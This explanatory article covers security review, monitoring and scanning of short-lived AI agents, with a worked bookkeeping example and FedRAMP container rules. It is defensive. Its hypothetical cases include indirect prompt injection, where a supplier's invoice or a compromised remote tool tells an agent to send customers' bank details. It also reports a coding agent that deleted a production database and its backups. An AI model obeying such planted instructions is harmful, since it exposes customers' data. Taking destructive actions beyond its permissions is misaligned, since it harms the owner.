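# Security review and evaluation of short-lived AI agents and software created on demand

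## What short-lived agents and on-demand software are

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions toward a goal and using tools to carry them out. For example, it might read a file, query a database or run a program, then use the result to choose the next step. Many agents are now created for a single task. Other software starts them, they run for a few minutes, and they are deleted along with the computing environment they ran in. On-demand software is code that a model writes when someone needs it, sometimes for a single use.

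Security teams designed most of their methods for long-running systems. A server that runs for years can be audited annually, but an agent that runs for six minutes has stopped before anyone requests a review, and the next agent may do the same job differently. Assurance (well-founded confidence that a system does only what its owner permits) therefore requires more than inspecting the running copy. The other possible grounds for assurance depend on the type of short-lived agent or software, and one task can involve several types.

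### One request, from start to deletion

A hypothetical company does bookkeeping for small firms and gives the routine work to agents. All its figures are illustrative. It starts 10,000 agents a day, evenly round the clock, and each runs for 6 minutes. They come from 12 templates. A template is the stored definition from which agents or containers start, and it specifies the image, model version, prompt, tools and permissions. Each running copy is called an instance. The company starts a new instance every 8.64 seconds and has about 42 running at any moment (10,000 × 6 minutes, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day). A scan at one moment could detect only those running instances.

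A customer asks why the payments to one supplier do not match the invoices. The request reaches an orchestrator, the software or agent that starts, schedules and stops instances. The orchestrator picks the reconciliation template and creates a container, an isolated process environment that starts from a stored image. The image is a fixed package of files: parts of an operating system, programs, libraries. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, the orchestrator turns each creation request into a specification with resource limits, network policies and a check that the container is ready. Limits of this kind make the container a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and systems the code inside it can reach. (Orchard also puts a small server into each container to execute commands, under the name "in-pod agent". That is ordinary server software,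 and anyone counting AI agents should leave it out.)

The agent starts work when its harness, the software around the model that manages its prompts, tool calls, permissions and loop, sends the customer's question to the model. The model proposes a tool call, such as a search for the supplier's invoices. The harness checks that the template permits the call, runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next call. Almost immediately, the agent splits the job between two sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. One collects the invoices. The other fetches the bank records and has to match them to the invoices. Because some payments cover three invoices at once, it writes and runs a forty-line script, which finds an invoice that the customer entered twice. The original agent corrects the ledger and replies to the customer. After six minutes,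 the orchestrator deletes the script and all three instances, each of which counts toward the day's 10,000.

Where logs are kept determines what record of a sandbox remains after it is deleted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox service in which a gateway assigns each new sandbox to a cluster of machines, and all later commands, including the one to delete it, go directly to that cluster. A log kept only at such a gateway would record that a sandbox started, but not what happened in it.

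Sub-agents make the trail even harder to follow. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes sub-agents that work with partial context and exchange information through shared workspaces, memory stores and tool outputs. The paper is a version of the AI company Perplexity's answer to questions from the US standards agency NIST. It warns of "implicit delegation", in which one agent triggers another's action without a clear chain of authorization. In the bookkeeping case, the invoice sub-agent might save a supplier's document to a shared folder, and the matching sub-agent might then obey an instruction the supplier had planted in it. (Hiding hostile instructions in material that an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection.) *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the games company Roblox, attributes part of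 the problem to developers handling identity and delegation in each application's own code, where they are hard to enforce consistently and hard to audit.

Not every environment is deleted, either. In Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA*, a sandbox has a name, sleeps when idle and wakes at the next request. InfoQ (2026) reported a talk on the same idea. In the typical workload it described, perhaps 20 of 1,000 users are active, and the other 980 virtual machines sleep, ready to resume exactly where they stopped. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek's sandbox service can save a snapshot of its disk at any point, and the service can later restore that snapshot as a new sandbox. An environment that ran for six minutes might return a month later with its old files, including the old version of a library that the company has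 since patched everywhere else.

### Three cases inside one task

The bookkeeping request contained a container, an agent and a script. They disappeared together, but they need different assurance.

The container started from an existing image. The company can examine the image's files without time pressure, and the result holds for every copy that starts from the same files and downloads no others while running. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes a way to check that condition. Registering a version of an agent freezes its definition, its skill packs (bundles of instructions and code for a type of task) and its sandbox image as one snapshot, and the platform monitors for drift from it. Of the three, a container from a reviewed image is much easier to assure than the other two.

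The agent's conduct is harder to review, because nobody wrote down in advance that it would start two sub-agents or which tools they would call. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary services, whose possible calls a reader can list from their code. An agent's model chooses its actions and their parameters during the task. The same paper holds that organisations discover agents rather than provision them. This is a problem for the inventory, the record of which templates and instances exist or have existed, who owns them and what they may do. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) consider applications in which agents may also change how agents, tools and data sources are connected while the application runs. They grant that conventional programs also misbehave, through bugs or break-ins, but argue that explicit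 code limits what such programs normally do, while a model's proposals have a long tail that is hard to anticipate.

A review before the task can still establish limits. If the template includes no payment tool and the sandbox blocks other routes to the bank, the agent cannot send a payment. But limits on each agent do not by themselves limit what a group of agents can do, so two templates that each look sensible to a reviewer can be unsafe in combination. Li and colleagues point to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security. Among agents, it occurs when an attacker manipulates an outer agent into instructing a more privileged inner agent to do something that neither the user nor the outer agent intended.

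A script that a model writes during a task is not in any image or template, so reviews done before the task miss it. Once the script is written, its text is fixed, and a scanner can check it before it runs if the harness allows time. In this respect, single-use code is easier to check than an agent's next decision. However, the checker lacks context. There may be no specification, tests or human author to consult, and a script that is harmless on public data may cause a serious leak when it runs on payroll data.

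There can also be a lot of such code. Lovable is a service that builds applications from users' descriptions. In a case study, Modal, which supplied the sandboxes, estimates that Lovable users built 250,000 applications in 48 hours. That is about 87 a minute, so reviewing each application for just one minute would have required 87 people working without a break. Software created on demand is also not necessarily short-lived, and some of those applications presumably stayed in use.

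### How many there are

Published figures mix the number of instances running at once with the number started in a day. The average number running equals the start rate multiplied by the average lifetime, so converting one figure to the other requires the average lifetime.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, which Raj reported on in *AI is now building AI*. That figure could mean 30,000 agents that each run all day or 7.2 million a day that each last six minutes, which are very different workloads for someone planning a review.

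Sandbox providers report larger totals. Modal runs "millions of sandboxes per day" and supports up to 50,000 at once per customer, according to two of its engineers, Weld and Adams, in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*. Part of the demand comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the scores. Weld and Adams write that it can require millions of sandboxes at the same time. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) adds that the rebuilt system should be able to create tens of thousands of sandboxes per second. Lupa.cz's *Boti včetně AI agentů tvoří většinu provozu na internetu*, whose sources include the chief executive of E2B, a Czech-American competitor, reports that over a billion sandboxes have been started on E2B's platform. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from a model developer, gives a capacity of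 10,000 isolated sandboxes in parallel for agents that operate phones, computers and browsers.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and Modal and E2B sell the sandboxes they are counting. A count of sandboxes is also not a count of agents, because one agent may use several sandboxes and some sandboxes only run a test.

Modal's numbers for the Lovable weekend give a rough upper limit on the average sandbox's lifetime. Over a million sandboxes ran, with at most 20,000 at once, so even if that peak had lasted the full 48 hours, the average sandbox would have run for less than 58 minutes. Some agents run far longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, among the longest sessions of its coding agent Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months, and Luo and Leon-Garcia cite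 a 25-hour run of OpenAI's Codex. Run times therefore vary widely, and the invented company's six minutes is only one example. The evidence also comes disproportionately from programming, which accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

### Who checks what

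People use "review", "audit", "evaluation" and "monitoring" loosely, and a company can do well at one while failing another.

A security review assesses whether a design or component is safe enough to use. The company's own security engineers usually do it before release, using scanners that look for known flaws, and they sometimes hire specialists for a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* describes a review of this kind that external tools and skills must pass. The steps are to verify the publisher, require approval according to risk, test the tool or skill in a sandbox, and check what it could do in combination with others.

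An audit checks whether an organisation followed the rules it claims to follow. Someone independent of the team that runs the system samples the records to see, for example, who approved a template, or who looked at an alert and when. A company whose agents behave badly can still pass an audit if it promised only weak controls and applied them.

Evaluation measures how an agent behaves or what it can do, mostly on test tasks, some of them hostile. Developers run many evaluations themselves, and outside groups run others. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has tested models for AI companies for years and is funded by donations rather than fees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, in 2026 METR also analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied from mid-August to late October, to estimate how much the company's development had sped up. METR called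 its access unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail it could publish.

Monitoring is meant to establish what the system is doing now. Operations and security staff are responsible for it, but at these volumes software does nearly all of it. Anthropic has one monitor that screens every agent action before it takes effect and another that examines activity afterwards. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 21,000 in total. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human, according to Raj. The number of blocked actions gives an idea of the monitor's workload, but not of how many harmful actions got through.

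A point-in-time assessment is any audit, scan, penetration test or evaluation that describes a system as it was when examined. Continuous monitoring means collecting and checking evidence throughout operation, either in response to events or at short intervals. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, uses the term "persistent validation" for repeated, largely automated checks that a service still meets its security goals.

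### What remains after deletion

Deleting a container removes its processes and local files. It undoes nothing that the agent did elsewhere. The corrected ledger entry survives the bookkeeping agent, as it should, but so may other things:

- Credentials stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them, and anyone with a copy can use them. Cloudflare adds them to requests at the network layer, so that the agent never holds them at all. Another remedy is a workload identity, a credential that a system issues to running software on the basis of verified facts about it, usually valid for minutes. Wu and colleagues narrow this further, with short-lived tokens that work only on one connection.
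- Changed data includes altered records, deleted files, sent emails and completed payments. Li and colleagues note that some unintended changes are difficult to reverse.
- Merged code, meaning code that has joined a shared codebase, can run for years after the agent that wrote it. Claude Code alone produces 2.6 million public commits (saved changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and inside Anthropic human review has become the bottleneck.
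- Cloud resources, such as a database or a storage folder that the agent created through a provider's interface, sit outside its container. They go on costing money, and may stay reachable from the internet, until someone removes them.
- Saved memory passes from one agent to later ones. A wrong fact in it can spread into later decisions, as Li and colleagues warn, and hostile instructions can persist in shared state in the same way.
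- Scheduled jobs start work at a set time, whether or not their creator still exists. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that keeps scheduled tasks in this form.

Unlike short-lived instances, such leftovers accumulate. Suppose one in a hundred of the invented company's agents leaves behind a scheduled job that nobody removes. After 30 days, the company still has only about 42 agents running at any moment, but it also has 3,000 leftover jobs.

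## Calculating what a periodic scan or audit misses

A periodic check can find a leftover scheduled job, because the job will still be there next month, but it has very little chance of finding the agent that created the job. That chance depends mainly on the agent's lifetime and the time between checks.

### Monthly scans and annual assessments

FedRAMP's older rules for US government cloud security are a useful example because they state the intervals between checks. *Vulnerability Scanning* requires a provider to scan its operating systems, web applications and databases for known flaws at least once a month. The *Continuous Monitoring Overview* adds a monthly inventory and a monthly list of open weaknesses with plans for fixing them. FedRAMP called this continuous monitoring, although the provider's reports were due monthly, annually or every three years.

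An independent assessor also examines the service at least once a year, but tests only some of its controls (specific safeguards, such as a rule about who may log in). According to FedRAMP's *Annual Assessments*, the assessor tests a core list of controls, those affected by recent changes, and any that nobody has tested within three years. Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, counts 129 core controls and says that assessors also test roughly a third of the others each year. Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)* shows that the rules also required a penetration test at least annually. Companies that handle payment cards can scan less often, but must do so at least once every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* adds that a penetration test complements scans but cannot replace them.

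FedRAMP is retiring its monthly scanning routine. In a June 2026 notice, it called the old process "insufficient" and made new rules mandatory from 7 December, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). The notice responds to a directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that ranks flaws by risk, for example by whether attackers already exploit them. FedRAMP did not give short-lived software as a reason. A faster schedule should shorten the time that a known flaw stays open, but catching an agent that runs for six minutes is a different problem.

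### The chance of catching one agent

Suppose a scan examines everything running at one instant and repeats after a time T. An instance lives for a time L, which is shorter than T. The scan catches it only if it started within the last L before the scan. If the instance is equally likely to start at any point between two scans, the probability is

P(caught) = L / T

If L is as long as T or longer, at least one scan is certain to catch the instance.

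The invented company's agents live 6 minutes, and a week has 10,080 minutes. A weekly scan therefore catches any given agent with a probability of 6/10,080, which is about 0.06%, or one in 1,680. The company starts 70,000 agents a week, so the scan finds about 42 of them and misses the other 69,958. (These figures, like all the company's figures below, are illustrative.)

On average, a scan finds the average number of agents running, which is the start rate multiplied by the average lifetime. This relation, known as Little's law, holds for long-run averages in any steady workload, even if starts are irregular and lifetimes vary. The company therefore cannot find more agents per scan by changing the schedule. Scanning less often only increases the number of agents that start and finish between scans.

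| Time between scans | Agents started in that time | Agents one scan finds | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 417 | 42 | 10% |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 42 | 0.42% |
| 1 week | 70,000 | 42 | 0.06% |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 42 | 0.014% |
| 1 year | 3,650,000 | 42 | 0.001% |

For its strictest class, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends daily checks of samples of similar machines. Even a daily check would miss more than 99% of the agents. To catch all of them, the company would have to scan every six minutes, or 240 times a day, which is effectively continuous monitoring.

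These numbers overstate what a scan catches, because real scans take time. If a scanner needs S minutes with an instance, the instance must have at least S minutes left, and the probability of catching it falls to (L − S)/T. A two-minute scan that started on all 42 agents at once would finish on about 28 of them, and a five-minute scan would finish on about seven.

### The chance of catching a template

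The 69,958 missed agents are all copies of 12 templates, and the scanner may need only one running copy of a template to find a flaw in it. Missing so many agents may therefore matter less than it sounds.

Assume that copies of a template start at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. If m is the average number of copies running, the probability that a scan finds at least one is

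P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−m)

If the company uses its templates equally, it starts 833 agents a day from each. Then m is 833 × 6/1,440, or 3.47, and a scan has about a 97% chance of finding a copy of a given template. If the company uses a template only 20 times a day, m is 0.083 and the chance is about 8%. On average, it would take 12 or 13 weekly scans, about three months, to first catch that template.

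Agent templates are unlikely to be used equally. *Characterizing Serverless Workloads* (Akbari, Lazreg and colleagues, 2026) compares eight public activity traces from serverless platforms, where a provider runs customers' small programs, called functions, on demand. In Huawei's latest trace, the most popular 1% of functions handled over 99% of requests. Functions are not agents, but if the use of agent templates is anywhere near as uneven, scans will keep finding the same few popular templates, while most of the others will be closer to the 8% case.

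The assumption of random, independent starts also needs checking. *Practical Scheduling for Real-World Serverless Computing* (2021) gives it some support. The paper analysed two weeks of Microsoft's data and found that the starts of individual functions were, on average, about as bursty as a Poisson process. However, agents that start sub-agents break the assumption. If the 833 agents always start in groups of three that run and stop together, the average number running is still 3.47, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 97% to 69%.

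Time of day can matter more. In IBM's trace, Akbari and colleagues found that requests fell by 68.8% from the daily peak to the overnight low, and by an average of 58% at weekends. If the number of instances followed the number of requests, a scan in the quietest hour would find less than a third as many as a scan at the peak. A fixed timetable is worse still because it can miss the same instances every time. If a template runs only at nine each morning and the scan runs at three each Sunday night, the scan will never catch it.

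Scanning at random times fixes this easily. L/T then holds for every agent, whatever its schedule, and the chance of catching a template equals the share of time when at least one copy is running. That share is 8.3% for 20 copies spread evenly over the day, but only 0.4% for 20 copies that all start at nine o'clock. Random timing therefore removes the blind spot, but a batch that rarely runs is still hard to catch.

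### Long-lived agents dominate the sample

A scan over-represents whatever runs longest, because the chance of capture is proportional to lifetime. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, and a few unusually long-lived agents are enough to cause it.

Suppose 1% of the company's agents live for 10 hours instead of 6 minutes. The 100 long-lived agents that start each day run for a combined 60,000 minutes, and the 9,900 short-lived ones for 59,400. A scan now finds about 83 agents, and half of them are long-lived. The agents in the scan have an average total lifetime of about five hours, compared with 12 minutes for all agents started.

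This can badly distort a compliance figure. If all the long-lived agents have properly restricted permissions and none of the short-lived ones do, about half the agents in the scan will pass, although the true proportion is 1%. An analyst can correct the figure by weighting each agent by one divided by its lifetime, but only if someone recorded when each agent started and stopped.

### How long containers and functions last

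Measured lifetimes vary widely between platforms. In the Huawei trace, Akbari and colleagues found that 90% of instances lasted no more than 45 seconds. A scan every 30 days would have at most a 1 in 57,600 chance of catching a given one of these instances. *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (Joosen, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes a month of activity on the system, with 85 billion requests and 11.9 million cold starts (cases where the platform had to create a new instance because none was ready).

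The median instance on IBM's platform lasted about 284 seconds, but a tenth of instances lasted more than seven days, and some ran for the full nine and a half weeks of the trace. Akbari and colleagues attribute the long lifetimes to two settings. By default, one instance can handle 100 requests at once, so overlapping requests keep it busy. Customers also keep a minimum of one instance running for at least half of the workloads.

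Length bias would be extreme on such a platform. Those two percentiles alone imply that, in a steady workload, the shorter-lived half of all instances would make up less than 0.3% of the instances a scan found. An engineer looking at the results might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the platform rarely starts short-lived instances.

An instance can also remain after its work is finished. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) reports that most serverless providers kept idle instances for 8 to 20 minutes after the last request. In the newer traces, the typical request takes only milliseconds to execute. A scan is therefore likely to catch a rarely used function while it is idle. The scan can then check the function's files, but it gives no evidence of how the function behaved.

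The main figures for containers in general come from a vendor, Sysdig. Its *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* found that 74% of containers lived for five minutes or less and 60% for one minute or less. A year earlier, Sysdig had put the share under five minutes at about 70%. Lifespans were longer in 2019, when half of containers lasted at least five minutes, according to Sysdig's founder.

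Sysdig sells real-time container security and draws its data from its own customers, so its figures should carry less weight than the academic traces. The figures also include containers that run a brief automated test, fail a health check or crash, though Sysdig attributes only a fraction of the one-minute lifetimes to errors. Neither Sysdig nor the academic traces give separate lifetimes for AI agents. Six minutes is still plausible for the invented company, since it is longer than most of Sysdig's containers last and not far from IBM's median.

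### Which defects a periodic scan can find

A periodic scan is reasonably good at finding defects that every copy of a template shares. If the image of a popular template contains a vulnerable library, every copy contains it too, and the first weekly scan has a 97% chance of finding a copy to examine. For the template that runs 20 times a day, a year of weekly scans at random times has about a 99% chance of catching at least one copy, though the flaw may sit there for months first. One annual check has only the 8%. (Scanning the stored image avoids the wait altogether, and FedRAMP's older rules already required it before deployment.)

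The template must also stay the same long enough for a scan or assessment to catch it. L/T applies to versions of a template just as it does to agents. If the company revises a template every week, each version lives seven days, so a scan every 30 days catches 23% of versions and an annual assessment catches 1.9%. The assessor's report might accurately describe a version that the company replaced days later.

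Defects that arise in one instance are much harder to catch. For example, a single agent might obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice. A weekly scan has a one in 1,680 chance of running during that agent's six-minute life. If the agent reads the invoice in its fifth minute, only its last minute shows anything wrong, and the chance of scanning it then is one in 10,080. The scanner would also have to recognise the misconduct, which a tool that searches for outdated libraries would not do.

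Periodic scans can also miss repeated misconduct. If one agent in a thousand misbehaves, the company has 70 cases a week, but a weekly scan has only about a 4% chance of happening while any of those agents is running. After a year of scans, the chance of having caught at least one is just under 90%. By then there have been about 3,650 cases, and if the security team has found only one, it may well treat it as an isolated fault.

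An auditor who works from stored records has better options. A random draw from a complete log of starts gives every agent the same chance of selection, however briefly it ran, so the length bias disappears. The number of records then becomes the limit. If a proportion p of agents went wrong, a random sample of n records includes at least one of them with probability

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

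If one agent in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 25 records has a 2.5% chance of including a faulty agent's record. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3,000 records, each detailed enough to show what the agent did.

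## Reviewing the template instead of every instance

The invented company starts 3.65 million agents a year, all of them copies of 12 templates. Even if it revises every template weekly, it creates only 624 versions a year, so one thorough review covers about 5,850 agents on average. The saving depends on inferring that an agent is acceptable because it started from an acceptable template and nothing important has changed since. Engineers have an established procedure that makes this inference fairly safe for ordinary containers, but the procedure supports only part of the inference for agents.

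### From a stored image to a running container

Engineers first build a fixed image from a written recipe that lists every program and library with its version. They also harden the image by removing unneeded programs and choosing strict settings. A hash function then turns the contents into a short fingerprint, called a digest. Changing even one byte changes the digest, so a digest identifies one exact set of files, but it does not measure their quality.

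Next, a scanner compares the programs and libraries in the image with lists of known flaws. A clean result means the scanner found no known flaws on that date. The result can go out of date even if the image doesn't change, because researchers keep finding flaws in old software.

The company then signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key's holder approved those exact files, but not that the files are safe. If an intruder alters the recipe before the build and nobody notices, the company will sign a malicious image, and the signature will still be valid.

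Before a new container starts, a start-up gate checks the image's signature and last scan date, and blocks the container if either check fails. The gate has to compare digests rather than names, because someone can move a name such as "reconciliation-latest" to a different image. The gate's log can show that every container that passed through the gate started from approved files. It doesn't record containers started by another route, so the company must also close those routes.

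Finally, to fix a library, engineers build a new image instead of repairing running containers. They take the image through the same steps and let its copies replace the old ones. Because the copies are short-lived, the last agents using an old image finish within six minutes of the company withdrawing it. Sleeping and saved sandboxes are an exception, because they can bring the old files back unless the gate also checks them when they resume.

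### Rules for containers in US government clouds

*Vulnerability Scanning Requirements for Containers* (FedRAMP, 2021) made most of this procedure mandatory. Its listed risks included "ephemeral instances that are not tracked" and tampering with the registry, where an orchestrator fetches images. Providers could use only hardened images. An independent assessor had to validate the hardening process and the automated tools that build and deploy containers, but not each running container.

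Providers had to scan every component of an image before deployment. A 30-day window began when the image entered the production registry, and only containers from images scanned within the last 30 days could run. Engineers had to make any patch or settings change in a replacement image, never in a running container.

If researchers publish a flaw the day after a scan, up to 29 days can pass before the next scan, and in that time the company starts about 24,000 agents from the affected template. Scanning all 12 stored images every day would take little compute and would cut the delay to a day.

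The deployment tools also had to include a way to stop non-compliant containers from starting. But for images whose scans had expired, FedRAMP accepted alarms that alert an operator, because a registry often cannot enforce a policy itself. Schellman's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Security Requirements for Containers* (2021) likewise treats automatic alerts and an orchestrator that deploys only compliant images as alternatives. Alerts are the weaker option for short-lived agents, because if an operator takes an hour to respond to an alarm about one template, about 35 more agents start from it.

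Under the inventory rules, each class of image had its own identifier. Providers had to track individual instances automatically and link each one to its image, but could keep those records internally. In Schellman's example, a provider running 1,000 instances from 10 images needs only 10 entries for them in the inventory it submits.

A provider loses this concession if it scans running containers with security sensors, monitoring programs that run beside them. It must then list every container that a sensor scans, unless it can use sampling. The hypothetical company would submit 12 entries if it scanned images, and perhaps 300,000 a month if it put sensors on every agent. The rule therefore gave providers a reason to prefer image scans, even though image scans, unlike sensors, can't detect changes made after a container starts.

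In its later scanning guidance, FedRAMP also required providers to tag all ephemeral assets as ephemeral, because they often cause mismatches between the inventory and the scan results. Suppose an assessor compares a list of the company's 42 running agents with a scan made ten minutes later, and none of the 42 appear in the scan. Without a tag, the assessor cannot easily tell whether the agents finished normally or the scanner missed them.

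The same guidance allowed providers to scan a random sample of copies each month. To do so, they had to show that the copies were identical and discuss any unexpected difference in scan results with the government official responsible for the authorisation. The official could then withdraw permission to sample and require scans of everything. Comparing the results is a useful test of the whole method, because two copies of one image should give the same results, and a difference suggests that something changed after start-up.

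### What the 2026 rules keep

FedRAMP marked these container rules as legacy content in June 2026, when it launched its Consolidated Rules, and they are now only reference material. Neither the new vulnerability rules nor FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), a list of security outcomes for the newer of its two certification tracks, mentions containers. In the older track, Rev5, FedRAMP is removing nearly all of its own guidance on individual controls. According to InfusionPoints (2026), a compliance firm, the guidance for the scanning control now only refers providers to the new vulnerability rules.

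Much of the substance survives in more general terms:

| Older container rule | Nearest rule or indicator in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scan every image before deployment and every 30 days | Providers should automatically check samples of new or changed resources. They should check everything unlikely to drift every month or every six months, depending on the certification class |
| Block non-compliant containers | Providers should not deploy new resources with flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers exploit |
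| Patch the image, never the running container | Providers redeploy version-controlled resources "wherever reasonable" |
| Give each class of image an identifier and track instances automatically | Providers generate real-time inventories automatically when needed |
| Sample identical copies, with official approval | Providers may sample "effectively identical" resources unless this makes detection worse |
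| Tag ephemeral assets | No specific counterpart |

The biggest loss is the old blocking rule. Providers should keep out flaws that attackers already exploit, but no current requirement is as firm as that rule. An indicator on automatically enforcing the intended state of systems comes close, but it is optional. The wording on replacing systems has also softened. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) asked for "immutable infrastructure", meaning systems that nobody alters after deployment. An earlier text of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* called for redeploying immutable resources "wherever possible". Neither indicator now uses the word "immutable".

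The new rules are stricter in other areas. One indicator calls for cryptographic integrity checks, which digests and signatures can provide, whereas the 2021 container rules did not mention signing. FedRAMP also now counts an outdated description of a safeguard as a vulnerability in itself. If the company's official record described an approval gate that engineers had switched off, the company would have to find and fix the discrepancy as it would a flawed library.

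FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that providers must now define many requirements for themselves. Existing Rev5 certifications remain active until at least the end of 2028, but FedRAMP plans to revoke the certification of any provider that does not follow the new vulnerability rules after the grace period. A provider with a working pipeline of image scans, signatures and gates has good reason to keep it, since it is still one of the simplest ways to meet the general requirements.

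How often a provider should check a resource now depends partly on drift, which FedRAMP (2026) defines as change that takes a resource away from its "intended and assessed state", for example in its configuration, software, privileges or running processes. In the strictest class, providers should check every seven days for resources that are likely to drift and every month for others. A container that runs for six minutes from a fixed image has little opportunity to drift. An agent in that container can start new processes within seconds, so it arguably belongs among the resources likely to drift, but a seven-day interval is useless for an agent that runs for only minutes.

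### Versions and bills of materials for agents

A signed image covers the agent's files, but the agent's behavior also depends on a model, a prompt, tools and permissions, which may all sit outside the image. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) proposes ways to bring these parts under similar control. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research institute RAND and the funder Schmidt Sciences, and they drew on a workshop of researchers. The paper lists work to be done and reports no trial showing that its proposals reduce attacks.

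One proposal is a bill of materials for agents. Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components of a program. The agent version would add information for tracing the origin of models and data, checking permissions and auditing guardrails. If researchers found that a particular model version was easy to manipulate, the company could search its 12 lists and find out within minutes which templates used it. Nichols and colleagues note that someone still has to draft the formats and work out which data serves which security goal.

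They also call for agent versioning. For the invented company, version 31 of the reconciliation template might specify the image's digest, the model version, the full prompt, the tools, the permissions and the templates from which the agent may start sub-agents. Changing any of these would create version 32 and trigger a review. (The contract-centred architecture described earlier freezes versions in a similar way.)

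A version number is a weaker guarantee of behaviour for an agent than for ordinary software. Two copies of an agent may act differently on the same task, and Nichols and colleagues point out that small changes to a model's internal parameters can greatly alter its behaviour. A company that rents its model over the internet cannot compute a digest of those parameters, so it must trust the provider to keep the version fixed. Nichols and colleagues suggest starting with the parts engineers can freeze, such as containers, code and settings, and then attaching the results of standard behavioural tests. At a minimum, these tests could show that two agents have grown less alike, and on which tasks.

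The case for disposable agents begins with the difficulty of recovery. After an attack, a company would like proof that its agent works as it did before, but nobody has a general way to provide it. TrojAI, a US research programme, spent millions over six years on detecting tampered models. It had some success, but its techniques require some prior knowledge of the examples the model classifies, and researchers have not extended them to the most advanced models. If an agent is cheap to replace, the company can avoid much of this problem by deleting it and cloning another from a validated template for a single use. This works only if the attack affected that copy alone, because tampering with the model or the template would affect every clone.

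### The security benefits of a short life

Short-lived agents are hard to inspect, but their short lives protect them in several ways. One is that they have less time to drift. Suppose administrators and automatic updates make one unrecorded change to a machine every 30 days, on average. A server would collect about 12 such changes in a year, while only one in 7,200 six-minute containers would receive one. The agent may make many more changes to its own container, but those disappear when the orchestrator deletes the container.

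An intruder also has less time. Someone who breaks into one of the company's containers at a random moment has three minutes left on average, which is not long for a person to explore the system and arrange permanent access, but software can do damage faster. SC Media (2026) reported a talk by Ben Hanson of Zenity, which sells security for agents, about a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, a fortieth of a container's six minutes. An intruder can also automate the break-in and repeat it, because the next copy of the same template, with the same flaw, starts 104 seconds later on average.

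The benefit of a clean restart is harder to dispute. At the same conferences, Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian argued that people should delete and replace agents when something goes wrong, as they do with cloud servers. Stopping a suspicious bookkeeping agent loses at most six minutes of work, so the company can stop agents on fairly weak evidence, provided it saves the logs first. Nichols and colleagues add that operators should restrict how an agent that shows problems can write to memory, so that it cannot poison what later agents read.

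In *Marketing or Added Value?*, a paper from the security training organisation SANS, Everling (2025) finds that checks before deployment are valuable for short-lived containers. He argues that run-time security becomes essential as containers run for longer, because it limits the damage from a successful attack. This advice makes sense for a container whose program does the same few things every time, but it applies less well to agents. How much run-time checking an agent needs depends more on what it can do than on how long it runs, because an agent with broad permissions can do serious damage in its first minute, even without an intruder in the container.

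### When an agent no longer matches its template

FedRAMP allowed sampling only for standard images that do not change once running. An agent can defeat the purpose of that condition even if no file in its image changes.

Suppose the reconciliation template uses a remote tool, another firm's service that converts scanned invoices into text. The company's reviewer tests and approves the service in March, and the template stores its address. In May, someone breaks into that firm and alters the service so that every result includes an instruction to send the customer's bank details with the agent's next request. The image still has the same digest, a valid signature and a clean scan, so the gate lets every agent through, and about 833 agents a day receive the hostile instruction.

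The company could avoid this by running its own copy of the converter inside the image, where the ordinary review covers it. If the tool has to stay remote, the harness can compare the tool's description with the approved one at each connection. This catches changes to the description, but an attacker can change only the results. The harness therefore also has to limit what data the tool receives and treat its results as untrusted.

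Many developers keep prompts outside the image so they can improve the wording without a rebuild. If each agent fetches the latest prompt when it starts, a developer can change the behaviour of every new agent without a review. The company can prevent this by including the prompt's digest in the template version. It cannot do the same for the customer's question or the supplier's documents, which are new each time and may contain instructions.

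Memory undermines the idea of a disposable agent. Nichols and colleagues observe that an agent's behaviour changes as its memory and planning adapt to its interactions. If an agent saves a false note, replacing the agent with a fresh clone of the template does not help, because the clone loads the same memory. A restart is clean only if the agent begins with no memory or with memory that someone has checked.

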